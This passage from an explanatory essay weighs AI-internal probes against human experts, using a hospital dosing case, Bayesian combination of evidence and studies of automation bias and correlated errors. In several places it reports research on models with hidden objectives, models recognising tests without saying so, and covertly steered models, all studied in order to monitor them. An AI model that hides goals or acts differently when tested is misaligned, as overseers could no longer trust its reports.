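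Using the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average solves this problem but causes more false alarms, because a long harmless prompt has many more chances to produce a stray high score. One such probe missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a compromise that averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. This probe missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, even though its training included no long examples. It still missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories, so the redesign handles longer prompts but not every kind of change.

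The hospital could have the same problem if it validated its probe on one-paragraph questions and doctors then started pasting in entire patient records.

### When there is less to find

A lower score on new material doesn't always mean the probe or the model has got worse. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe score with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well simple features of the input predict the answer, and the ceiling is how well anything could predict it from the whole input.

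Garg tested the idea on small models that combine the results of several studies into one estimate. To weight the studies properly, a model has to estimate how much the true effect varies between them, which isn't given in the input. Garg probed for the total weight the studies should receive and measured the result with R², the share of the variation a prediction accounts for. Because the data were artificial, Garg could calculate the floor and ceiling exactly.

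| | Original studies | Noisier studies |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Probe's R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of the gap recovered | 78% | 82% |

The last row is the probe's distance above the floor divided by the ceiling's, so 0.63/0.81 for the original studies and 0.31/0.38 for the noisier ones. The raw score fell by more than a third, but only because noisy studies contain less information about how much the true effect varies. The model represented the available information about as well as before.

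A low floor can also strengthen the case for a probe. Garg examined published truth probes trained on comparisons of numbers and found that wording alone was enough for 97–99% accuracy on statements of that kind, so the probes' success there meant little. On Spanish–English translations, a text classifier with the same training performed at chance, while the probes reached 97%.

Outside artificial tasks nobody knows the ceiling. A practical substitute is to train a fresh probe on the new material and see how well it does, which gives a lower limit on what is there to find. The results of Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, allow this comparison. They had models write programs and then say whether each program was correct, and used software tests as the ground truth. These are the AUROCs for Qwen3-Coder when the probes moved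 from programming puzzles to practical tasks:

| What the probe predicts | Puzzles | Practical tasks, old probe | Practical tasks, fresh probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program is correct | 0.844 | 0.656 | 0.688 |
| The model's verdict is correct | 0.699 | 0.480 | 0.639 |

For the program itself, the old probe did nearly as well as the fresh one, so most of the drop in performance came with the harder material. For the model's verdict, the old probe dropped to chance, although a fresh one still detected a signal. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, report similar failures when they move probes between models.

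Campos and colleagues also found that much of what carried over was the ability to recognise hard problems. When they switched programming languages, AUROC for program correctness was 0.67–0.81 across all problems, but only 0.58–0.64 when they compared different programs for the same problem. A dosing probe with this weakness would flag difficult patients. Those flags would help overseers decide which answers to double-check, but would help little in judging whether the dose the pharmacist approved for one of those patients is wrong.

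The overseer needs to know why a score is low because the remedy depends on the cause. If a fresh probe does better, the engineer should retrain. If the correct dose depends on the patient's weight and the notes leave it out, no probe can make up for that. A pharmacist who can have the patient weighed can get evidence that the model never received.

### Which cases count as similar

The overseer therefore needs the probe's record on cases like the one in front of her. Overall, 64% of the hospital's 125 past flags were correct, but the disputed flag concerns an antibiotic for a patient with failing kidneys. Suppose that 24 of the 30 flags about antibiotics were correct (80%), compared with 9 of the 20 about patients with failing kidneys (45%). Only 4 flags involved both, and 2 of those were correct. Each of these rates is accurate for a group that includes this case.

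Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Hans Reichenbach pointed out in 1949 that a single event belongs to many classes, which give it different probabilities. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of it affect all the main interpretations of probability, though it is often treated as a difficulty only for people who define probability as frequency. Devanesan (2023) similarly argues in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* that doctors who call a probability their degree of confidence must still decide which objective considerations should count.

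Calibration doesn't settle the matter either. A probe can be calibrated across all patients but badly miscalibrated for those with failing kidneys, if its errors for everyone else offset the errors for that group. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues that anyone who knew the right reference class for each individual could look up the outcome's frequency in that class and wouldn't need calibrated scores. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) simply suggests choosing a method that is calibrated on the sets one cares about.

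One way to do that is multicalibration, which *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) credits to Hébert-Johnson and colleagues. It requires the scores to be calibrated on many overlapping groups at once, such as antibiotics, kidney patients and children. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that such statistical tools can reduce the problem when somebody makes many predictions, but can't solve it for one individual.

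That is most of what the hospital needs, because it must set a policy as well as settle one dispute. The groups should reflect changes known to affect probes, including the source, length and style of the question. The overseer should also choose the groups before a dispute arises. Otherwise the engineer can cite the 80% for antibiotics, the pharmacist can cite the 45% for kidney patients, and both will be quoting the record correctly.

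### How many local cases are enough

Narrow groups are more relevant but contain fewer cases. With 9 correct flags out of 20, the Wilson interval, a standard 95% confidence interval for a proportion, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n),

where p = 0.45, n = 20 and z = 1.96. This gives (0.546 ± 0.238)/1.192, or 26% to 66%. The interval includes the overall figure of 64%, so 20 cases can't show that the probe does worse on kidney patients. For all 125 flags, the same formula gives 55% to 72%.

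A 95% confidence interval of about ten percentage points either side needs roughly 1.96² × 0.25/0.1² = 96 flags. Since the probe flags one answer in eight, the hospital would have to run it on about 770 answers about kidney patients, but pharmacists would need to check only the flagged ones. Measuring sensitivity requires more checking, because it takes about 96 wrong answers, and at a base rate of 10% somebody has to check about 960 answers to find them.

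Even large samples leave the rate of rare errors uncertain. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) reports a probe that wrongly flagged 1 of 479 harmless prompts, or 0.2%, with an interval that extends to 1.2%.

Gao gives a minimum for setting a new threshold. Suppose the engineer collects the scores of m correct answers about kidney patients and sets the threshold at the highest. The true false-positive rate will exceed 5% only if none of the m scores came from the top 5% of such scores, which has a probability of at most 0.95^m. For 95% confidence that it won't, m has to be at least

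log(0.05)/log(0.95) ≈ 58.4,

so 59 answers. A 10% limit needs 29. One of Gao's own tests had only 23 suitable cases, so it could support neither threshold. The answers must also be independent, so ten questions about one patient don't count as ten. And the calculation covers only false alarms. A threshold this strict may miss most of the wrong doses.

Training a readout can take far fewer labels than checking it. With ten labelled pairs from the area in question, Sadhu and colleagues' readouts reached an AUROC of 0.939, close to the 0.952 they reached with all the training data. A hospital could therefore retrain its probe for kidney patients in an afternoon but then need months to learn how often the new flags are right.

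In the meantime, the overseer can combine the local and overall records. If she treats the overall 64% as worth 20 additional cases, her estimate for a kidney flag is (9 + 0.64 × 20)/40, or about 55%. Treating it as worth 5 cases gives 49%, and 100 cases gives 61%. Choosing the weight means judging how much kidney patients differ from everyone else, which pharmacists may do better than the engineer. Another 76 checked flags would bring the local record to 96, and the choice of weight would then matter much less.

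## How reliable experts are and how they respond to contrary instruments

The hospital can count a pharmacist's mistakes the same way it counts the probe's. Suppose it looks up what the pharmacist on duty decided about each of the 1,000 past answers. He objected to 70 of the 100 wrong answers and 27 of the 900 right ones, so his sensitivity was 70% and his false-positive rate was 3%. He approved 30% of the wrong answers and 97% of the right ones. His approval therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.31 and lowers the chance of error from 10% to 3.3%, compared with 2.3% when the probe doesn't flag an answer.

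An overseer without such a record has to judge the expert's reliability from other evidence.

### How a layperson can choose between experts

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a non-expert can choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments each side gives, the number of other experts who agree, assessments by people qualified to judge experts (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Goldman was writing about people, but an overseer can use most of the same kinds of evidence to judge a readout.

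Arguments are the hardest kind of evidence to carry over from experts to readouts. A layperson usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. But she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman thinks this is some evidence of greater expertise, although a polished speaker can fake it. The pharmacist can explain his reasoning about the patient's kidneys and respond to questions, while a linear probe only outputs a number. An engineer can argue for the probe's reading, but that mostly shows how much the engineer knows. Although free-text readouts look more like arguments, their fluency doesn't show that they are accurate. Lek and colleagues found that the source text failed to support most of the readouts' assertions.

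Agreement among experts is weaker evidence when they all got their opinion from the same source. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Agreement among five probes trained on the same pharmacists' labels is weaker evidence for a similar reason.

For a probe, the rough equivalent of a credential is passing a test by an outside body. Goldman points out that examiners certify trainees who have mastered the methods and beliefs the examiners consider fundamental, so the examiners' mistakes can pass to the trainees. A probe that passes a test against experts' records can likewise inherit the experts' mistakes.

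A pharmacist who has already approved a dose has an interest in defending it, and a company that sells a probe has an interest in advertising its best AUROC. Biased training data can still skew the probe's scores, even though the probe has no reputation to protect.

Track records carry over best to instruments, and Goldman suggests they may also be the layperson's best evidence about people. They work because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. Most people can't follow the calculation behind a predicted eclipse, but they can see whether it happens.

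*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) doubts that a layperson who tries to choose between experts will reliably end up with a better-justified judgment. An overseer is better off than Goldman's layperson because she can have a track record produced if none exists. This is much faster for the probe, which can score a thousand old answers in minutes, than for a pharmacist, who would need weeks.

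### When experience produces good judgment

When there is no track record, an expert's working conditions give some indication of how far to trust him. Daniel Kahneman, known for studying the errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, known for studying its successes in people such as fire commanders, agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuitive judgment in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009). The expert's surroundings must be regular enough that some cues predict the outcome, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. The expert's confidence is not a reliable sign that either condition is met. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that the conditions are linked, since experience can't provide accurate feedback about an unpredictable task.

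Physicians work in a fairly regular environment, because bodies respond to drugs in broadly similar ways, but how much feedback they get depends on the task. A doctor who injects a drug to lower someone's blood pressure sees the effect within minutes. Hospitals routinely measure blood levels of a few antibiotics, such as vancomycin and gentamicin, so a pharmacist who doses them soon finds out when a dose was wrong. Nobody measures the levels of most other drugs, and a slow recovery could mean that the dose was too low or just that the infection was severe. The same pharmacist's judgment may therefore be excellent for one antibiotic but untested for another.

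A geneticist who classifies DNA variants also studies something regular, but she may wait decades to learn whether the carriers of a variant fall ill, and often she never finds out. She learns sooner whether other geneticists agree with her. Written criteria make her verdicts more consistent, but she learns little from daily practice about where the criteria are wrong.

An auditor who reads AI transcripts for signs of dishonesty is worst placed on both counts. What she learned from one model may not hold for the next. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, recognised tests better than Opus 4.5 but mentioned less often that it was being tested. She also rarely finds out whether a model was lying. She can practise on models that researchers have given a secret. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave four teams such a model. Three found its hidden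 aim, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, didn't. This practice gives proper feedback, but only on artificial secrets, so whether an auditor's skill carries over to real ones is as uncertain as whether a probe's does.

In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, the philosopher Mizrahi cites evidence that expert judgments under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, or even than chance, and that experts have much the same biases. That seems too sweeping to apply to the hospital's problem. Kahneman and Klein treat long-range political events and individual share prices as essentially unpredictable, so experience can't teach experts to predict them, but experts can learn from experience about drug dosing.

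### Clinicians against formulas

A linear probe is a formula, and psychologists have been comparing formulas with experts for over seventy years. In 1954, Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' judgments about people with predictions made by entering information into a fixed formula. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well as the clinicians.

By the 1990s there were 136 such studies. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, counted 64 that favoured the formula, 64 with roughly equal results and 8 that favoured the clinician. They suspected that those 8 were due to chance and to extra information that only the clinicians had. A 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found that formulas were about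 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were substantially better in 33–47% of studies and clinicians in 6–16%, depending on the analysis.

In these studies, the formula typically matches the clinician or does modestly better. One reason is that a formula always gives the same answer to the same information, and a clinician may not. But the studies don't show that a probe will beat a pharmacist. Their formulas used facts about the person being assessed, such as test scores and case history, while a probe uses activations from a model given information about the patient. The studies are better evidence against relying on unaided judgment than for trusting any particular readout.

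#### The broken leg

Meehl also described a case in which the expert should overrule the formula. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday because he nearly always does, but somebody learns that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in the data behind it, so anyone who knows about the injury should ignore the prediction.

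The example is persuasive because the fact is certain, almost settles the outcome by itself, and is missing from the formula. The pharmacist would have a similar fact if the patient had started dialysis that morning and nobody had told the AI system. Dialysis removes many antibiotics from the blood, so a dose that looks too high for failing kidneys might be right. The pharmacist's impression that the patient is sturdier than the notes suggest wouldn't be a fact of this kind.

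Experts tend to see too many exceptions to a formula's predictions. Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed the early research in *Clinical versus actuarial judgment* (1989) and reported that when clinicians were free to depart from a formula, they turned right predictions into wrong ones more often than they corrected wrong ones. Field studies since then have mostly had similar results. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied 15 companies that had started testing applicants for low-skilled service jobs. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendation ended up with workers who left sooner.

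The most informative study, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), examined bail decisions by judges who could see an algorithm's recommendation. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They appeared to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking but uninformative events.

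Experts can also notice when an instrument has malfunctioned. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child-abuse hotline where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with other information about the family. An auditor who sees a strange deception score has much less information to check it against.

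### Telling lies from truth

Psychologists have tested how well people detect lies far more thoroughly than they have tested auditors. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 judges who tried to tell lies from truths as they heard or watched them, without special training or equipment. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

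They caught 47% of the lies and mistook 39% of the true statements for lies, so their verdict of "lie" has a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. If half of the statements are lies, that verdict raises the chance that a statement is a lie from 50% to 55%. The probe in Hollinsworth and colleagues' hidden-goal tests caught a median of 40% of the lies at a 2% false-positive rate, a likelihood ratio of 20.

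Professional experience doesn't seem to make people better at detecting lies. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, reviewed 108 studies and found that police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists were no more accurate than other people, and that confidence wasn't significantly related to accuracy. There is also little sign that a few people are exceptionally good at it. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, a later analysis by Bond and DePaulo found that the best individual scores, around 75%, were no higher than the top scores guessing would produce among so many people.

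How best to help auditors depends on why people are poor at detecting lies. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, found that people fail more because liars give few useful cues than because people rely on the wrong ones. They concluded that making liars and truth-tellers behave more differently is an easier way to improve lie detection than teaching people which cues to look for. This suggests that an AI auditor should change the situation instead of practising on more transcripts, for instance by giving an agent a task in which a false report will be inconsistent with the logs.

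The comparison between people and the probe isn't entirely fair. The judges in these studies mostly heard a stranger once, whereas an auditor can reread the transcript, repeat a question a hundred times and compare the answers. The probe also had an advantage, because researchers had deliberately trained the lies into the models. Still, the fact that a denial reads as sincere gives an auditor very little evidence on its own.

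### When the answer key is wrong

Researchers usually score both probes and AI systems against experts' answers. Two studies from autumn 2026 show how often those answers can be wrong, at least in physics, where people can settle a dispute by redoing the calculation.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems that specialists contributed with their solutions. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using web search and computing tools, got 49 right. It first appeared to have missed several more, but when the researchers consulted the specialists about those problems, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions. Once corrected, those solutions all agreed with the model's answers.

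A contradiction from a very accurate source is therefore a good reason to recheck an expert's work, but it doesn't prove the expert wrong. Without web search, the same model failed three further problems, two of which it had labeled impossible to solve. Chandra and colleagues also ran each test only once.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review six published question sets. The physicists examined 98 questions from the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from specialists, on which graders had rejected the model's answers. They found a fault in the question or its official answer in 86 cases and a mistake by the model in 8. In a set of 50 condensed matter problems, they repaired 29 and discarded one. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on that set then rose from 61% to 87%.

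Many of these faults were ambiguities or missing assumptions rather than wrong answers, but either kind would harm a probe trained or tested on such a set. The reviewers could also see the model's answers, which may have swayed some of them.

The hospital's own figures could change in the same way. It counted 45 of the probe's 125 flags as false alarms because its dosing standard supported the answer. If a careful review found that the standard was wrong in 9 of these cases, the share of correct flags would rise from 64% to 71%. But reviewing only the false alarms can't lower that share, so the hospital would also have to recheck a sample of the 80 flags it counted as correct. Reviewing only disagreements would also miss any mistakes that the probe and the standard share.

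In medicine, an expert's accuracy also depends heavily on the case and on what he can consult. In October 2026 *Science* published a test of Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO, which, as Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes, decides what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and revises its hypotheses as the results come in. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the scores:

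| | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases, with references | 83% | 36% |
| The same cases, physicians without references | – | 22% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians worked alone on simulated cases, so the study didn't test teams of specialists or measure patient outcomes. The hard cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes puzzles that most doctors get wrong, so the 36% figure doesn't estimate how often physicians are wrong on an ordinary ward. But textbooks and online references alone raised physicians' accuracy by 14 percentage points. The overseer should therefore find out whether the pharmacist looked the dose up or approved it from memory before she gives his approval much weight.

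### Experts who see the instrument's verdict

So far the expert's verdict and the instrument's reading have been separate. If the pharmacist sees the flag before he decides, it partly shapes his verdict, and experiments show that experts waste much of the information in such readings.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports the most detailed of these experiments. In it, 180 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Each radiologist gave probabilities for various conditions, with and without an AI system's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. A panel of five experienced radiologists provided the standard for judging these probabilities.

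The AI system was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average. Their accuracy rose when the system was confident and fell when it was unsure. Seeing the patient's clinical history did improve their accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' answers with the conclusions they would have reached by combining the evidence correctly, and found two mistakes. The radiologists gave too little weight to the AI's prediction relative to their own opinion, and they treated the two as independent, although both came from the same image. Given these mistakes, the researchers calculated that it would usually be better to assign a case either to the radiologist or to the AI than to have the radiologist decide with the AI's help.

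In other experiments, experts followed an instrument too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms they classified correctly.

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
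|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half right when the suggestion was wrong. Teaching doctors about AI may not be enough to keep wrong suggestions from misleading them. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 44 physicians completed 20 hours of training, which included how to evaluate ChatGPT's output critically, and then diagnosed written cases with its advice. Those who received sound advice scored 85%, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half of the cases scored 73%.

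People can also reject an instrument that is better than they are. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people became less willing to rely on a statistical model after seeing it make mistakes, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. But people don't dislike algorithms in general. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore found that laypeople gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm. Experienced forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, which made them less accurate.

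One habit can produce both of these findings, though they may look contradictory. Suppose a radiologist always settles halfway between her own estimate and the AI's. She thinks there is a 20% chance of pneumonia and the AI's estimate is 90%, so she reports 55%. If the patient has pneumonia, she has given a good prediction too little weight, and if not, she has let a bad one mislead her. She lacks a way to tell which predictions deserve more weight. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the AI's confidence could have given the radiologists some guidance, but a badly calibrated probe's confidence would not.

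*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that required a decision. Where people alone did better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but where the AI alone did better, adding a person made the results worse by 0.54.

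That pattern makes sense if people are better at judging when to rely on an adviser in areas where they are more competent than the adviser. It also means that showing an expert a readout is riskiest where the readout outperforms the expert by the most. Auditors judging honesty could usually end up in that position. The experiments tested image classifiers, statistical models and chatbots, and a bare probe score gives the expert even less to examine than most of these.

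The overseer needs to know whether the pharmacist approved the disputed antibiotic before or after seeing the probe's flag. His record of objecting to 70 of 100 wrong answers comes from judgments he made before seeing any flag. If he saw the flag first and approved the dose anyway, he may have known something decisive, such as the patient's new dialysis, or he may have remembered the probe's last false alarm. The old likelihood ratio of 0.31 doesn't apply in either case, but the overseer can ask him what he knew that the probe's reading didn't reflect.

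## Combining a readout with an expert opinion

The probe's flag and the pharmacist's approval are both evidence about the disputed dose. Bayes' rule combines them:

odds of error after both = starting odds × ratio for the approval × ratio for the flag

Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 9 by the likelihood ratios from the hospital's records, 0.31 for the approval and 16 for the flag, gives odds of about 0.55 to 1, or a 35% chance that the dose is wrong. The chance would be 64% based on the flag alone and 3.3% based on the approval alone.

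Even if the pharmacist approved the dose before he saw the flag, this calculation still assumes that his errors and the probe's are independent, given whether the answer is right. That means the probe flags 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right answers, whether or not he approves them.

### The flag's record on approved answers

Errors are rarely independent, because some cases are harder for everyone. Suppose half of the hospital's 100 wrong answers are easy to spot and half are hard. The pharmacist misses 5 easy ones and 25 hard ones, while the probe misses 20 hard ones and no easy ones. Even if their errors on the hard answers are unrelated, the probe misses about 40% of the pharmacist's 25, so both miss about 10 answers. If their errors were independent across all 100 answers, both would miss about 6 (30% × 20%).

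The overseer doesn't have to assume anything about this overlap if she knows the probe's error rates among the answers that the pharmacist approved. She can then use

ratio for the flag = P(flag | wrong and approved) / P(flag | right and approved)

and the calculation is exact however much the errors overlap. Suppose the probe flags only 12 of the 30 wrong answers that he approved (40%), and still flags 5% of the right ones. The ratio is then 8, and the chance that the dose is wrong falls to 22%. If the subject is also unfamiliar, so that the probe flags 20% of the right answers he approved, the ratio is only 2.

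| Among answers the pharmacist approved | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Ratio | Chance the dose is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 80% | 5% | 16 | 35% |
| Overlapping misses | 40% | 5% | 8 | 22% |
| Overlapping misses, unfamiliar subject | 40% | 20% | 2 | 6% |

A probe with an overall sensitivity of 80% can catch only 40% of the wrong answers that the pharmacist misses, as long as it flags 68 of the 70 that he objects to. The overseer therefore can't work out the figure she needs from the probe's general record. But the hospital can measure it by running the probe on past answers that the pharmacist approved without seeing a flag, then checking the ones it flags. If the probe and the pharmacist tend to miss the same errors, the hospital's 1,000 past answers would yield about 56 flagged answers to check, enough to estimate the share of correct flags to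 within roughly ten percentage points.

When the probe and the pharmacist tend to miss the same wrong answers, his objection to an unflagged answer is also weaker evidence that the dose is wrong. If their errors were independent, the dose would be wrong in 35% of such cases. With the overlap in the table's middle row, the figure is 7%, because the probe misses only 2 of the wrong answers that he catches. Agreement between them is less reassuring too, since the chance that an approved, unflagged answer is wrong rises from 0.7% to 2.1%.

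### How far errors can overlap

A formula for the rate of joint error makes it possible to compare overlap across studies. Among wrong answers, let E₁ be 1 if the pharmacist misses the error and 0 if he catches it, and let E₂ be the same for the probe. Their averages are the miss rates p₁ and p₂. The product E₁E₂ is 1 only when both miss, so its average is the rate of joint error. By definition, the covariance of E₁ and E₂ is that average minus p₁p₂. It also equals the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations, and a variable that is 1 with probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). Putting these together gives

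joint error = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁))√(p₂(1−p₂))

For the hospital, p₁ is 0.30 and p₂ is 0.20, so the joint error rate is 0.06 + 0.183ρ. With overlapping misses, the readout and the expert both miss 18 of the 100 wrong answers, so ρ is about 0.65.

The miss rates themselves limit the overlap:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ joint error ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

The probe misses 20 answers and the pharmacist misses 30, so they can have at most 20 misses in common. The correlation therefore can't exceed 0.76, even if the pharmacist misses everything the probe misses. If they have no misses in common, the probe would catch all 30 of the answers he misses.

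False alarms can also overlap, which makes a flag from the probe alone more credible. The probe flags 45 right answers, and the pharmacist objects to 27 right answers. If the probe flags all 27 of those, only 18 of its false alarms fall on answers he approved. If it flags none of them, all 45 do. So among the approved answers, the probe could have flagged between 10 and 30 wrong ones and between 18 and 45 right ones. The hospital's separate records of the pharmacist and the probe therefore show only that an answer flagged by the probe alone has between an 18% (10 out of 55) and a 63% (30 out of 48) chance of being wrong.

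The best case for an overseer is negative correlation, where each source tends to be right when the other is wrong. Byun and Wilder (2026) show in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* that a decision-maker can then find strategies that guarantee an improvement, even without knowing exactly how good each source's information is.

### Shared errors between models

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured the overlap for pairs of language models. They gave 15 open models the same claims from five datasets and counted how often both models in a pair accepted a false claim. They measured acceptance first by each model's probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether the claim was true, then by a linear probe on its activations. The models answered "Yes" too readily, so to make the comparison fair, the researchers set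 each model's cut-off so that its answers accepted as many claims as its probe did.

| Share of false claims | Models' own answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept the claim | 13.3% | 9.1% |
| Expected if errors were independent | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Added by correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the probes' greater accuracy. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of the models' answers (an average ρ of 0.28 against 0.25). With another type of linear probe, joint acceptance fell from 14.5% to 8.8%, but the correlation rose by 0.12. The comparison also favours the probes, because they were trained on labelled claims, while the models answered without such training.

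Disagreement between two probes revealed only about 40% of the more accurate one's mistakes. Pairing models from different developers reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but it reduced joint acceptance only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with the other type of probe joint acceptance didn't fall at all.

These results come from checking models against other models. A pharmacist has different training from a language model and can examine the patient, so his errors may overlap less with a probe's. But if the probe was trained on pharmacists' judgments, the overlap may be greater.

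### Overlap between readouts and people

No study seems to have measured the error correlation between probes and qualified experts, but two from autumn 2026 come close. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 questions, such as whether a message was deceptive or an AI agent's plan was unsafe. When they took the most common answer of three raters, human errors had a correlation of 0.41 with a model's errors, compared with 0.60 between the errors of two models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini. These figures cover all questions, not just false claims, so they aren't comparable with Gorbett and colleagues' 0.28.

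The human groups were right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet 65.3%. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time, so combining them could have improved accuracy a lot.

A probe achieved little of that gain. Shi and colleagues trained one on the activations of Qwen3.5-9B to estimate whether the model's answer was correct, then kept whichever answer, the model's or the humans', had the higher confidence. Accuracy on 371 questions about deception was 47.7%, against 46.9% for the human groups alone and 53.9% for a perfect choice between the two answers. On 511 plans for AI agents, the combination did worse than the humans alone (82.6% against 84.7%). The raters were not experts, and an expert's confidence might be a better guide.

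The overlap also depends on what the expert sees before judging. When raters could see three candidate answers from Sonnet, the groups' overall accuracy barely changed. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, however, the groups were right only 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% without its help. Shi and colleagues didn't assign raters to these conditions at random, so other differences may have contributed. But if suggestions have this effect, a pharmacist who sees the probe's score before judging will tend to share more of its errors.

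In the other study, *What the model knows but does not say* (2026), two physicians read 234 medical answers from Google's Gemma-3, some of which researchers had covertly steered. An AI judge read a free-text readout of the model's internal state. In a task about drugs, the judge detected 95% of the steered answers from the readout with one steering method and 79% with another. The physicians flagged 87% and 74% on average, and the differences between the judge and the physicians weren't statistically significant.

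Those separate rates don't show how often the physician and the readout miss the same answers. If the physician misses 13% of the steered answers and the readout misses 5%, the readout could catch anywhere from 62% to all of the physician's misses.

In another task, the steering made the model leave out signs of disease, and the physicians flagged almost none of the answers. When an expert approves nearly everything, the approval provides almost no evidence. The approved cases are nearly the same as all cases, so the probe's general record applies without adjustment. The same reasoning holds for an auditor who reads identical denials from an honest model and a lying one.

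### Counting the same opinion twice

A probe trained on pharmacists' labels can share the errors of the pharmacist on duty even if neither one's verdict influences the other's. Suppose pharmacists learn an outdated rule that makes 18 of the hospital's correct doses look too high. The pharmacist on duty objects to all 18, and they account for most of his 27 mistaken objections. The probe flags the same 18 because it learned the rule from his colleagues' labels.

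An overseer who treats the pharmacist and the probe as independent would calculate a 98% chance of error whenever both object. But if both object to 56 wrong answers and these 18 right ones, the true chance is about 76%. Her estimate is too high because she has counted the rule they share twice. If the hospital's dosing standard contains the same rule, she won't see the problem in her records, because those 18 answers will be listed as wrong.

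Random errors in the labels do less damage. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) simulated them for a probe that distinguished two kinds of failure in medical answers. Flipping 37% of the labels at random reduced the probe's accuracy from 66.3% to 60.7%; guessing would score 50%. The paper cautions that real disagreement between annotators may be more systematic.

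Two probes can share errors even when they are trained on separate examples. When Gorbett and colleagues split the examples this way, the correlation fell by 0.043 for one type of probe and not at all for the other. The labels for both halves came from the same source, so any mistaken rule behind them would have remained in both.

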